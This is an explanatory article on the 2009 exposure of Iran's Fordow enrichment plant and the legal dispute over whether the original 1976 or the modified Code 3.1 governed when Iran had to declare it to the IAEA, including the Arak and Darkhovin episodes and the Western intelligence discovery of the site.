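# The 2009 exposure of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant and the dispute over when Iran had to declare it

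## Nuclear safeguards and the two versions of the reporting rule, 1974 to 2003

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain about 20 km north of the city of Qom. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear sites, about the plant on 21 September 2009. Four days later the United States, Britain and France exposed it publicly at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh. Iran maintains that it gave notice in time because no nuclear material had yet entered the plant, while the IAEA maintains that notice was due as soon as Iran decided to build. They disagree about whether the older or the newer version of a reporting rule called Code 3.1 applied.

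### What an enrichment plant does

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and typically to about 90 percent for a weapon.

Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. The operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feeds it into a cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, so the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants connect centrifuges in cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

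The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in 1,000 are uranium-235. If the process lost none of those 7, the centrifuges would have to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4 percent, a reactor grade, leaving 7 in 175. They would have to remove only about 167 more to reach 90 percent, leaving 7 in just under 8. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, which changes the figures but not the pattern. Inspectors cannot tell from the machines what the owner means to make. They have to track what goes in, what comes out and how enriched it is, which they can do only at a plant the IAEA knows about.

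### The treaty, the Safeguards Agreement and the Subsidiary Arrangements

Iran is a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article III also requires these states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory or under its control. A separate agreement between each state and the IAEA sets out the procedures.

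Iran signed its Safeguards Agreement on 19 June 1973, and it entered into force on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's register of treaties. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) gives the articles' aim as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time and deterring it through the risk of early detection. Article 8 requires Iran to inform the IAEA about its nuclear material and the features of its facilities relevant to safeguarding that material, but limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs.

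The Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed document that Iran and the IAEA negotiate under Article 39, set out how all this works in practice. They have a General Part for the whole country and a separate attachment for each facility. In the legal history *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, Ford (2012), a former US envoy on nonproliferation, explained that the procedures are set out separately because they need frequent adjustment as plants grow and stocks of material rise or fall, and because the agreement cannot hold that much detail. Iran and the IAEA were to try to have the Subsidiary Arrangements in force within ninety days of the agreement. The General Part dates from 1976.

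The two documents also change in different ways, which became important later. An amendment to the Safeguards Agreement must go through the same steps as the agreement itself, including any that Iran's constitution requires. The Subsidiary Arrangements can change "by agreement between the Government of Iran and the Agency", without amending the Safeguards Agreement. Under the IAEA's standard form for these arrangements, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), an exchange of notes is enough. Acton (2009) pointed out in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that national parliaments do not have to ratify the arrangements. Lawyers have since disputed whether the arrangements legally bind a state.

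The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, oversees the agency's staff, called the Secretariat. The Board judges whether a state has complied and can report it to the UN Security Council.

### Design information and what inspectors do with it

Code 3.1 is the part of the Subsidiary Arrangements that sets the deadlines for design information. This is the description of a facility that a state gives the IAEA, on a form called the Design Information Questionnaire. Article 43 of Iran's agreement lists what it has to contain:

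- the facility's identity, general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location;
- its general arrangement, including the form, location and flow of nuclear material and the layout of the important equipment;
- the features that bear on accounting for the material, containing it and keeping it under surveillance;
- the operator's procedures for accounting and control, including how it will measure flows and take stock.

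For an enrichment plant, design information includes where the cylinders of UF6 arrive, how the gas moves through the cascades, and where the enriched product and the waste leave. Iran may ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive drawings in Iran, so that it doesn't have to send them to Vienna.

The IAEA uses the information to plan its inspections. It divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where it can compare the uranium that entered with what left and what remains. It then decides where to measure, where to put seals and cameras, and when the operator will take a physical inventory. If the IAEA learns of a plant late, it has to fit all this around equipment already in place.

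Under Article 48, inspectors also visit the plant to check it against the design description, a process known as design information verification. One purpose, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), is to make sure that nobody builds "diversion pathways" into a facility, meaning routes by which material could leave without passing a measurement point. The right to make these visits lasts for the life of the plant, whether or not nuclear material is present. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history of the safeguards reforms of the 1990s from two US national laboratories, notes that visits during construction are particularly valuable because inspectors can readily see some details of a design only then. It adds that the IAEA rarely rechecked a design before the reforms.

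### The three texts side by side

Three provisions govern when Iran must supply design information on a new facility. Article 42 of the Safeguards Agreement leaves the exact time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements. The IAEA quoted the original 1976 text of Code 3.1 in a May 2007 report. The modified Code 3.1 appears in the IAEA's standard form, on a page dated July 1992.

| Provision | Key wording | Event that sets the timing | What the state owes |
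|---|---|---|---|
| Article 42 (1974) | "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility" | First arrival of nuclear material, with no number of days | Design information |
| Original Code 3.1 (1976) | "normally not later than 180 days before the facility is scheduled to receive" its first nuclear material | Scheduled first arrival of nuclear material | Completed questionnaire |
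| Modified Code 3.1 (standard text since 1992, accepted by Iran in 2003) | "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorize construction has been taken" | The decision to build or the authorization, whichever comes earlier | Preliminary design information, with more to follow |

Suppose a government decides in January 2001 to build an enrichment plant, starts construction in January 2002 and plans to bring in the first uranium in January 2007. Under original Code 3.1, it must send the IAEA a questionnaire by July 2006, 180 days before the uranium arrives, so it can build for four and a half years without telling the IAEA anything. Under modified Code 3.1, it must provide preliminary information in January 2001 and further details as the design develops. It must then submit a completed questionnaire by July 2001, at least 180 days before construction starts, and, by the original deadline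 of July 2006, another that describes the plant as built.

Under the paper that the Board approved in 1992, the preliminary information had to cover only a facility's identity, character, purpose, capacity and location, plus whatever the state already knew about the flow of material and the layout of the main equipment. The standard form also lets the state and the IAEA agree on a later date if the state cannot fully complete a questionnaire on time.

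The two versions differ in which event starts the duty to report. Under the original text, the deadline is counted back from the first delivery of nuclear material, whose date the state chooses. Rosenthal and colleagues noted that this leaves no fixed reporting time, so a state can finish a plant and leave it empty without having to report it until it schedules that delivery. The word "normally" loosened the limit further. According to the Board paper, by 1992 states were sending their information between 30 and 180 days ahead.

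A decision to build is harder for an outsider to date, since it may exist only in a government's files, but construction shows that the decision has already been made. An undeclared nuclear facility found under construction is therefore a breach of modified Code 3.1, provided that the state intended the site for that use when work began. The same discovery would not prove a breach of original Code 3.1, because the state could say that it planned to report the facility later.

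Article 42 is worded loosely enough to allow either version of Code 3.1. The IAEA's Legal Adviser called the article "broadly phrased" in 2009 and noted that the agency had for many years accepted the original version as satisfying it.

### Iraq and the reform of 1992

The IAEA changed the rule because of what it found in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave its inspectors far wider powers than usual, and they uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons program there. Iraq had a safeguards agreement of the same type as Iran's. IAEA inspectors had been visiting its declared facilities for years, and at the Al Tuwaitha research center Iraq had done some of the secret work in buildings next to the ones they inspected.

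Much of what Iraq had done was a violation under any reading, since it had concealed nuclear material. Its uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira and an electromagnetic enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya were already working with uranium. Three other sites were at an advanced stage of construction but had not yet received nuclear material: Ash Sharqat, a second electromagnetic plant; Al Furat, a production-scale centrifuge plant; and Al Atheer. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that Iraq was "under no firm obligation" to tell the IAEA anything about these sites until 180 days before the material came in. They wrote that the same gap would let a state that never meant to declare a plant nearly finish it, or even finish it, while still complying with its agreement.

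Even if Iraq had still hidden its plants under an earlier deadline, others could have done more once they discovered one. At least one member state had suspected the Al Tarmiya site before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubted that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence. The IAEA could visit an undeclared site only through a special inspection, which governments regarded as confrontational. If building an undeclared plant had itself been a breach, the IAEA could have asked the government concerned directly whether it was building one.

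In November 1991 the Secretariat proposed moving the declaration trigger to the decision to build. It gave the Board three aims:

1. to make it less likely that a state could bring a plant to the point of operation without the IAEA knowing;
2. to remove doubt about whether a state intended to put a new plant under safeguards;
3. to help the IAEA work out its safeguards approach.

The last of these had nothing to do with cheating, because 180 days was too short even for an honest state. The final version of the Board paper, which Rosenthal and colleagues reproduced in an annex, explains why. The IAEA wanted time to get features that make inspection easier, including the accounting system, into the design, and such changes are easiest to make before construction starts. It might need to do research and development for an unfamiliar kind of plant. It also had to budget for the inspections and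 schedule joint work with the state and the operator, such as installing equipment during construction. Six months before the first delivery of uranium, most of those opportunities have passed, and in practice the IAEA sometimes had only one month.

The Board's members broadly accepted the principle but argued about the burden it would impose. Britain, France, Russia and the United States endorsed the proposal, and China made no comment. Germany, supported by Cuba, Canada and Egypt, objected that it would be difficult to say which information was relevant at the earliest stage of a project. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies often help to design a facility and would have to consent to sharing their drawings. India and Zaire considered early information too trivial and too expensive to collect, and Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines also worried about costs. India and Pakistan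 argued that the existing rules were adequate and that the problem was how states with full safeguards agreements carried them out. Rosenthal and colleagues interpreted this argument as self-interested, since neither country had such an agreement and both wanted to keep new measures away from their own facilities. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states supply the information in stages, and the approved text works that way.

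The Board approved the change in February 1992 as a request to states. It called on all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, to provide the information on the new timetable. It also asked those states and the Secretariat to adapt their Subsidiary Arrangements "where appropriate". Germany had secured this order, which put the duty under the safeguards agreements before the revision of the Subsidiary Arrangements. That September the Director General reported, in the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), that carrying out the decision required amending each state's Subsidiary Arrangements and that the Secretariat had begun consulting states. A state that did not agree to the amendment remained under the 1976 wording.

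### Natanz and Iran's letter of 26 February 2003

Iran did not agree for eleven years. According to Ford, the question hardly came up because Iran was hiding the extent of its program and so appeared to have little new construction to report. But Iran did sometimes give notice well before it had to. It declared a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan to the IAEA in 2000 and was still building it three years later.

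In August 2002 press reports described a large underground nuclear site under construction at Natanz, in central Iran, and a heavy water plant at Arak. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board in June 2003, describes what followed. At the General Conference in September 2002, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, to confirm the reports. Aghazadeh, who also headed the country's atomic energy organization, agreed to a visit. The two sides planned it for October, but it did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003.

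Iran showed ElBaradei two enrichment plants that it had not previously declared. One was a nearly complete pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, where workers had already installed more than 100 casings. The other was an unfinished commercial-scale plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

Under the original Code 3.1, Iran did not yet have to report the large plant, because it did not expect to install centrifuges there until early 2005. The pilot plant is a less clear case. Iran planned to start it up in June 2003 with tests of single machines. If those tests were to use uranium, the normal 180-day deadline fell in December 2002, about two months before the visit. However, other states had been reporting between 30 and 180 days ahead, and February was still within that range. The IAEA did not pursue the question, and its June report did not list the building of Natanz among Iran's failures.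 The failures it listed concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting it, the later use of that uranium and the places where Iran had stored and processed it. Iran should have declared those places even under the old rule because they held nuclear material. Its silence about the two enrichment plants was largely or entirely lawful, even though it was within months of starting one and well into building the other, far larger one, a situation the 1992 reform was meant to prevent.

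During the same visit Iran told ElBaradei that it would accept the change the Board had requested in 1992, and it confirmed this in a letter dated 26 February 2003. The IAEA treated the letter as completing the amendment and reported that, from that date, Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements required it to provide preliminary design information as soon as it decided to build or authorize a new facility. Ford attributed Iran's decision to embarrassment and fear of Security Council sanctions, when the United States was about to invade neighboring Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction. Ford is a severe critic of Iran, and this explanation is not compared with an Iranian account, but it fits the order of events.

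By then the modified rule was becoming the norm. Acton wrote in September 2009 that every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had agreed to it. Most of the states not bound by it had little to report. The IAEA's Legal Adviser counted more than 60 states that had operative protocols for small quantities of material and were not yet bound by similar provisions, along with 27 NPT parties that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

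For a time Iran acted in line with its letter. On 5 May 2003 it told the IAEA that it intended to build a heavy water research reactor, the IR-40, at Arak, with construction to begin in 2004. The original Code 3.1 would have let it wait for years before reporting this. It also gave notice of a fuel manufacturing plant at Esfahan, which it planned to start building in 2003 and operating in 2007. That same month it supplied preliminary design information on the plants at Natanz. Inspectors had already visited Natanz three times since March to verify the design, and had wiped surfaces at the pilot plant for traces of uranium. The plant should not yet have held any uranium, so these samples provided a baseline for judging later ones.

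### Why the rule is not part of the Additional Protocol

The modified rule, Code 3.1, is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements required by Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement. Accounts of the Fordow case often attribute it to the Additional Protocol, a separate and voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider information and access. Acton corrected this mistake within days of the plant's exposure. The Additional Protocol does not contain the request to modify Code 3.1, and the Board made that request in 1992, before it approved the Protocol's model text in May 1997.

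Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol about ten months apart, although Acton supposed that the two were confused because Iran had accepted them at the same time. Iran signed its Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, according to the IAEA's *Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards*, and said it was already acting in accordance with the protocol pending its formal entry into force. The measures' shared history may have added to the confusion. Both grew out of the discoveries in Iraq, and Rosenthal and colleagues treat the 1992 change to Code 3.1 as an early step towards the protocol. Modified Code 3.1 changes when a state must report a facility that it would have to report anyway. The Additional Protocol requires a state to report things that its safeguards agreement leaves out, such as research that involves no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access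 to more places.

The modified rule was in Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements, which under Article 39 change by agreement, but in March 2007 Iran announced on its own that it was going back to the 1976 text. If the rule had been part of Iran's Additional Protocol, Iran could have dropped it unilaterally, and there would be little to argue about over Fordow. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily and could stop doing so, because it has never entered into force. The IAEA's register, as updated in March 2026, lists only a date of signature.

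## Iran's return to the older rule, March 2007 to March 2009

Iran applied modified Code 3.1 for about four years, with lapses. In 2004, according to an Associated Press report carried by Ynetnews, it was late in telling the IAEA about tunnels at Esfahan meant to house part of its enrichment program. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to suspend enrichment and its heavy water projects. Iran continued both. On 24 March 2007 the Council adopted resolution 1747, which added to the sanctions.

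The next day, after a cabinet meeting, Iranian government spokesman Gholamhossein Elham said on television that Iran would stop applying "code 1-3 of minor arrangements", a garbled reference to Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements. According to IslamWeb's *Iran 'to limit IAEA co-operation'* (2007), Elham said the "illegal resolution" had forced the government to act on a decision by parliament about how far to cooperate with the IAEA. An account dated 28 March in Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007) presents the step as a return to what the NPT requires, which it describes as six months' notice before a plant starts up. The six-month deadline is in the 1976 text of Code 3.1, not in the NPT.

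### The letter of 29 March and Iran's reasons

Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, gave formal notice in a letter dated 29 March 2007 that Iran had "suspended" the modified Code 3.1, which it had "accepted in 2003, but not yet ratified by the parliament", and would "revert" to the 1976 version. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), a report to the Board that May, quotes the letter.

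Iran relied on its parliament in two different ways. In the letter, Iran argued that parliament had never approved the change. In June 2007, Soltanieh told the Board that Iran had to reduce its cooperation to obey a law that parliament had passed, according to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/BOG/IRAN* (2007), an American diplomatic cable that later became public through WikiLeaks. The first argument concerns whether Iran ever validly accepted the modified rule, and the second whether a later domestic law could release Iran from it. Iran had applied the rule since 2003 without a vote in parliament, and Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement requires only agreement between the government and the IAEA.

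Iran also gave a military reason in the letter. It wrote that the United States and Israel were threatening to attack it, and that while the threats continued it had to protect itself, including by "protection of information which can facilitate openly stated and aggressive military objectives". It accused the IAEA of having failed "systematically and repeatedly to maintain confidentiality of sensitive information", and said it would therefore limit the information it handed over. A few days later Hamidreza Taraghi, the international affairs chief of a conservative party in the governing coalition, made the same connection in public. He compared US deployments in the Persian Gulf to those before the invasion of Iraq and said, as Common Dreams (2009) reported, "We should not volunteer information regarding our nuclear sites". On the same day the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces predicted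 a massive American and Israeli attack on the region that summer.

The fear was plausible, because design information includes a plant's location and layout, which would help someone plan an air strike. Fear of an attack also explains why Iran withheld information only about future plants. Secrecy could protect only sites that nobody yet knew about, and Natanz was already an obvious target. Iran was giving the IAEA more access there, having agreed on 22 March, a week before the letter, to unannounced inspections of the large enrichment plant.

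But Elham had announced the decision as a response to the Security Council, and Iran kept giving that explanation. According to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/IRAN* (2008), Soltanieh told an IAEA briefing in November 2008 that Iran had suspended Code 3.1 because its case had gone "illegally" to the Council, and that it would apply neither the modified code nor the Additional Protocol in those circumstances. Iran had already responded to the 2006 referral by withholding information it used to provide, including under the protocol. The March 2007 timing fits this pattern of retaliation, though Iran may well have feared an attack too.

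When Iran made the change, David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told the Associated Press that Iran might be looking to build a "backup facility" for enrichment that would be safe from attack because it was undetected. In June the United States warned the Board that Iran could now build sensitive plants in secret and tell the IAEA about them just before they began operating.

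### The IAEA's answer

The IAEA replied on 30 March, the day after Iran's letter. It called Iran's decision "regrettable" and "contrary to the board's decision", presumably the one from 1992, and asked Iran to reconsider. It later reproduced both letters in a document for its members, GOV/INF/2007/8.

In his May report, ElBaradei gave two legal reasons for the IAEA's view that the modified Code 3.1 had never stopped applying. Under Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement, Iran could not modify agreed Subsidiary Arrangements on its own. The agreement also contained no mechanism for suspending provisions that the two sides had agreed.

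The point about modification rests on Article 39, which requires both sides to agree. The point about suspension rests on the safeguards agreement's silence, and Iran had chosen the word "suspended". Suspension alone, however, would have left no version of Code 3.1 in force, only Article 42's requirement to report "as early as possible". But Iran also put the 1976 text back in place. This replaced one agreed deadline with another, which is hard to distinguish from a modification.

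Neither side changed its position. In August 2007 the IAEA told the Board that there had been no progress on the issue, and it reported the same a year later.

### The reactor at Arak

Two weeks after its letter, Iran extended the argument to a facility the IAEA already knew about, the IR-40 heavy water research reactor at Arak, which Iran had declared in 2003 under the modified rule. A reactor of this type runs on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, and its used fuel contains plutonium, the other material suitable for a bomb. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop building the IR-40.

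In a letter of 13 April 2007, Iran objected to further visits to check the IR-40 reactor against its design information. Iran argued that under the 1976 text, to which it had returned, it would not yet have owed the IAEA any design information on the reactor. It said the reactor was at an early stage of construction and "far beyond receiving nuclear material", meaning that it would not receive any for a long time. Iran therefore considered a visit unjustified, especially as inspectors had already been to the site. The IAEA answered on 18 April, and the two sides exchanged three more letters over the next four weeks.

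The IAEA answered that Code 3.1 governs when a state hands over design information, not when or how often inspectors check it. Once Iran had supplied the information, the IAEA could continue verifying it at any stage of construction. But according to the US mission's account of the June 2007 Board meeting, Brazil remarked that there was no statement on whether visits should take place between the first submission of design information and 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That interval had hardly existed under the original rule, because states usually sent the information only near the end of construction.

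The United States told the Board that without visiting the reactor, inspectors could not check features such as the irradiation channels, where an operator can expose material to the reactor's neutrons. This mattered because Iran had a record of irradiating uranium without declaring it. The United States added that inspectors would not know until shortly before start-up whether Iran had installed hot cells, the heavily shielded rooms in which it could extract plutonium from used fuel.

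Iran still allowed some visits by inspectors. On 12 July 2007, during talks on a plan to settle the IAEA's outstanding questions, it agreed to a visit to Arak. Inspectors went on 30 July and found construction continuing. They were last there in August 2008. Iran then refused two requests, the second in a letter of 26 January 2009 that again referred to the dispute over design information (IAEA, 2009).

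At a briefing on 24 February 2009, Herman Nackaerts, a senior IAEA safeguards official, showed a recent satellite photograph in which the containment dome hid the reactor (US Mission in Vienna, *IAEA/IRAN*, 2009). The IAEA had relied on such images during the first refusal but could no longer use them to follow the work inside. If Iran had really objected to inspections because construction was at an early stage, its objection should have weakened as the building went up. Instead, Iran admitted inspectors in 2007 and refused them in late 2008, when the reactor was further along. Its decisions seem to have depended more on its relations with the IAEA and the Security Council than on the stage of construction. Inspectors were back at the reactor by November 2009.

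### The planned power plant at Darkhovin

The dispute over Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, was about when Iran had to declare a plant, whereas the dispute over Arak was about visits to a site it had already declared. Iranian officials had announced that the government had decided to build a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. Under modified Code 3.1, that decision required Iran to submit preliminary design information at once. The IAEA asked for the information in December 2007. The IAEA (2008) reported the following September that it had received nothing, and it still had nothing in early 2009.

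Iran finally sent the information on 22 September 2009, one day after it told the IAEA about Fordow. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), issued that November, Iran described a 360-megawatt pressurized water reactor. It planned to start construction in 2011 and commission the plant in 2015. Iran wrote that it was supplying the information out of a desire to cooperate, not because it was legally obliged to.

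On that schedule, the 1976 text would have let Iran wait until about 2014. Under the modified text, Iran was at least 21 months late, counting only from the IAEA's request. Iran had announced the Darkhovin project itself, so it had no secret to protect there, and the preliminary information would have been brief. It seems to have refused on principle, because supplying the information on time would have made it harder to maintain that the modified rule no longer applied. The announcement also meant that the IAEA did not have to prove when the government had made its decision.

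### The Legal Adviser's statement of March 2009

ElBaradei explained in his reports why Iran could not change the rule on its own, but he did not specify what kind of violation followed. At the November 2008 briefing, France asked whether Iran's refusal to allow a visit to Arak breached its safeguards obligations. Johan Rautenbach, the IAEA's Legal Adviser, replied that the IAEA had the right to ask for a visit and Iran had the right to refuse, but that the refusal was not consistent with those obligations.

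France asked again on 24 February 2009, and also raised the missing information on Darkhovin. Rautenbach declined to go beyond ElBaradei's report and said he would give a full answer only if the Board requested one. He complained afterwards to French and American diplomats that France and others had misused his earlier remark, which he called off the cuff. The US mission assumed he was acting on ElBaradei's instructions. It had heard that his office had already drafted the answer. Soltanieh asked France what it hoped to gain, since Iran's case was already before the Security Council.

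Rautenbach delivered the statement at the Board's meeting in early March. He cited Articles 8 and 42 of the Safeguards Agreement, which establish the duty to supply design information, and repeated the IAEA's position that the two sides could amend or suspend the Subsidiary Arrangements only by agreement. He said Iran's failure to provide design information on the modified timetable was therefore "inconsistent with Iran's obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". This failure included both the missing information on Darkhovin and the lack of updates to what Iran had supplied on the IR-40.

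Rautenbach then asked whether the same conduct also violated the Safeguards Agreement itself. He said this should be seen "in proper context", and that it was "difficult to conclude" that reporting on the old timetable "in itself constitutes non-compliance with, or a breach of" the agreement. He gave three reasons:

1. Article 42 is broadly phrased.
2. The IAEA had accepted the original Code 3.1 as meeting Article 42 for some 22 years before the Board's decision of 1992.
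3. Many states with small-quantities protocols or no comprehensive agreement were still not bound by anything like the modified rule.

The first two reasons support each other. A state that gave 180 days' notice in 1991 was complying with Article 42, and the wording of that article has not changed since. The Board could ask states to accept an earlier deadline in their Subsidiary Arrangements, but its request did not change their treaties. The third reason is weaker. States without a comprehensive agreement had no Article 42 to comply with, and most of those with small-quantities protocols had little to declare. Iran differed from both groups because it had accepted the modified rule and then abandoned it while building nuclear facilities. The IAEA noted later in 2009 that Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement in force that was not applying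 the modified rule.

Rautenbach's doubt was also narrow. He was answering a question about two reactors the IAEA knew about, and he considered only whether following the old timetable was a breach "in itself". He did not consider an enrichment plant that a state had been building without telling the IAEA.

He was firmer about the refused visits, finding that Iran's refusal was "inconsistent with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". The right to make the visits comes from Article 48 of that agreement, so it does not depend on which version of Code 3.1 applies. He acknowledged that the reactor was still some years from completion, but said that keeping inspectors out would make effective safeguards harder once it was finished, particularly because the design included large hot cells suitable for extracting plutonium. The visits were also meant to help the IAEA report on whether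 Iran had stopped work on the IR-40, as the Board and the Security Council had asked it to do.

Rautenbach ended the statement by discussing the word "non-compliance", which matters because the IAEA's Statute provides for reporting non-compliance to the Security Council. Rautenbach said that the Statute gives the word no meaning beyond its ordinary one, and that using it does not oblige the Board to do anything. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the Board may report Iran to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Before deciding how to respond, the Board must take account of the assurance that existing safeguards provide and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. On this reading, IAEA lawyers can say that a state's conduct is inconsistent with its obligations, but only the Board can decide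 how serious that is and how to respond.

The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/IRAN* (2009), a cable sent on 6 March, criticizes "obvious efforts to downplay" the implications for non-compliance. The US ambassador, Gregory Schulte, repeated an earlier statement that Iran was in apparent breach of its safeguards obligations and that its position on Code 3.1 showed "a willingness to commit future breaches". Schulte went further than Rautenbach, who doubted that late notice would breach the Safeguards Agreement.

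Other governments stayed closer to his distinction. The IAEA's *Record of the 1230th Meeting* (2009) shows that the European Union called the refusal at Arak inconsistent with Iran's safeguards agreement, while on Code 3.1 it supported the IAEA's request that Iran resume applying the modified text. Canada took a similar line. Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, insisted on the difference between legal obligations and voluntary steps to build confidence, but did not say which category the modified Code 3.1 belonged to. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China urged Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol in a joint statement that did not mention Code 3.1.

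## How Western intelligence found and watched the site before September 2009

When the Board discussed Arak and Darkhovin in March 2009, American, British and French intelligence services were already watching a tunnel complex near Qom. Their governments did not brief the IAEA about it until that September. The Americans had known of the site for several years by then, but they became confident that it was an enrichment plant only in 2009.

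### Why they expected a second plant

The three services had been looking for a plant like Fordow because Natanz, which was exposed in 2002, had become a poor place to enrich uranium for a bomb. An American official explained the reasoning on the day of the Pittsburgh announcement, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran began enriching uranium to weapons grade. If Iran expelled them first, other governments would assume that Iran was about to begin. A government that wanted the option of a weapon would therefore do better to build another underground plant and keep it secret.

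Western agencies suspected that Iran could also develop its centrifuges openly at Natanz and move the improvements to the hidden plant, according to *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Deccan Herald.

This reasoning gave the services a good reason to search, but no indication of where to look. It also created a risk that analysts expecting to find a hidden enrichment plant would mistake an ordinary military tunnel for one.

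### What the US government stated

The fullest official account comes from the White House transcript and two short American papers, which the Institute for Science and International Security posted as *U.S. Statements Regarding the Disclosure of the Qom Enrichment Plant* (2009). The officials in the transcript are unnamed, but the White House released it.

The US government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* places the plant in a tunnel complex on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Iran had been building there for several years. Iran's civilian atomic energy organization managed the project, but only its most senior officials knew of it. The Americans expected the plant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges and to be unable to enrich uranium before 2010.

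The other paper, the US government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, says the United States had watched the site "for several years". Evidence that accumulated early in 2009 gave the US government "high confidence" that Iran intended the site for enrichment. Around that time, intelligence indicated that Iran was installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need.

At the White House briefing, officials would not say which of the three countries had found the site, or in what year. They said construction started before March 2007, when Iran announced its return to the 1976 rule, but would not be more specific.

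Leon Panetta, the CIA director, said on the record in Time's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* that he was told of the site in January 2009, during the change of administration. The CIA then spent months seeking better intelligence and "conducting covert operations into that area". Panetta would not describe the operations or explain how the agency had concluded that the plant was nuclear.

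### What newspapers reported from unnamed officials

Journalists' sources gave different dates for the discovery. Time reported that the site first drew attention in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. According to the Guardian, analysts trying to work out what the missiles were protecting then saw extensive digging in satellite images. A Washington Post article reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009) dated the discovery to "early 2007". A later Post article, republished by the International Reporting Project as *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*, reported that intelligence officials had been studying the site since at least 2004.

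These dates may refer to different stages, since an agency can photograph a military tunnel for years before suspecting that it has a nuclear purpose. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, claimed in December 2005 that tunneling near Qom was for an underground nuclear facility.

The later Post article also described how the agencies learned what the tunnels were for. They intercepted communications that revealed the planned number of centrifuges, and by 2008 they had made a series of breakthroughs, including learning how much electricity the plant would use. According to The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), three Western officials said that Alireza Akbari, whom Iran later executed, had supplied intelligence on Fordow that Britain shared with its allies in 2008. Britain has never acknowledged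 that Akbari worked for it. Officials told the New York Times that in spring 2009 the agencies saw equipment going into the tunnels.

The New York Times noted that the officials it interviewed wanted the story known because it supported their case against Iran. They told the newspaper that the plant would use the P-1, an old centrifuge design from Pakistan, although the U.S. government's talking points issued the same day state that the United States did not know which type Iran intended to install.

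### Why a tunnel was not enough

During excavation, a centrifuge hall looks much like a store for ammunition or missiles. Paul Brannan, an imagery analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, said in IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) that the Iranian military had hundreds of such tunnel sites. The anti-aircraft battery suggested only that Iran valued this one, and it could also have been part of a decoy. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told Time that some analysts had warned the site could be meant to distract them from a facility elsewhere.

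A site's purpose becomes clearer when workers install equipment with few other uses, such as rows of centrifuges and the piping between them. At the White House briefing, a reporter asked an official whether centrifuges, piping or something else had established the site's purpose. The official did not specify, but said the case had grown stronger as construction went on.

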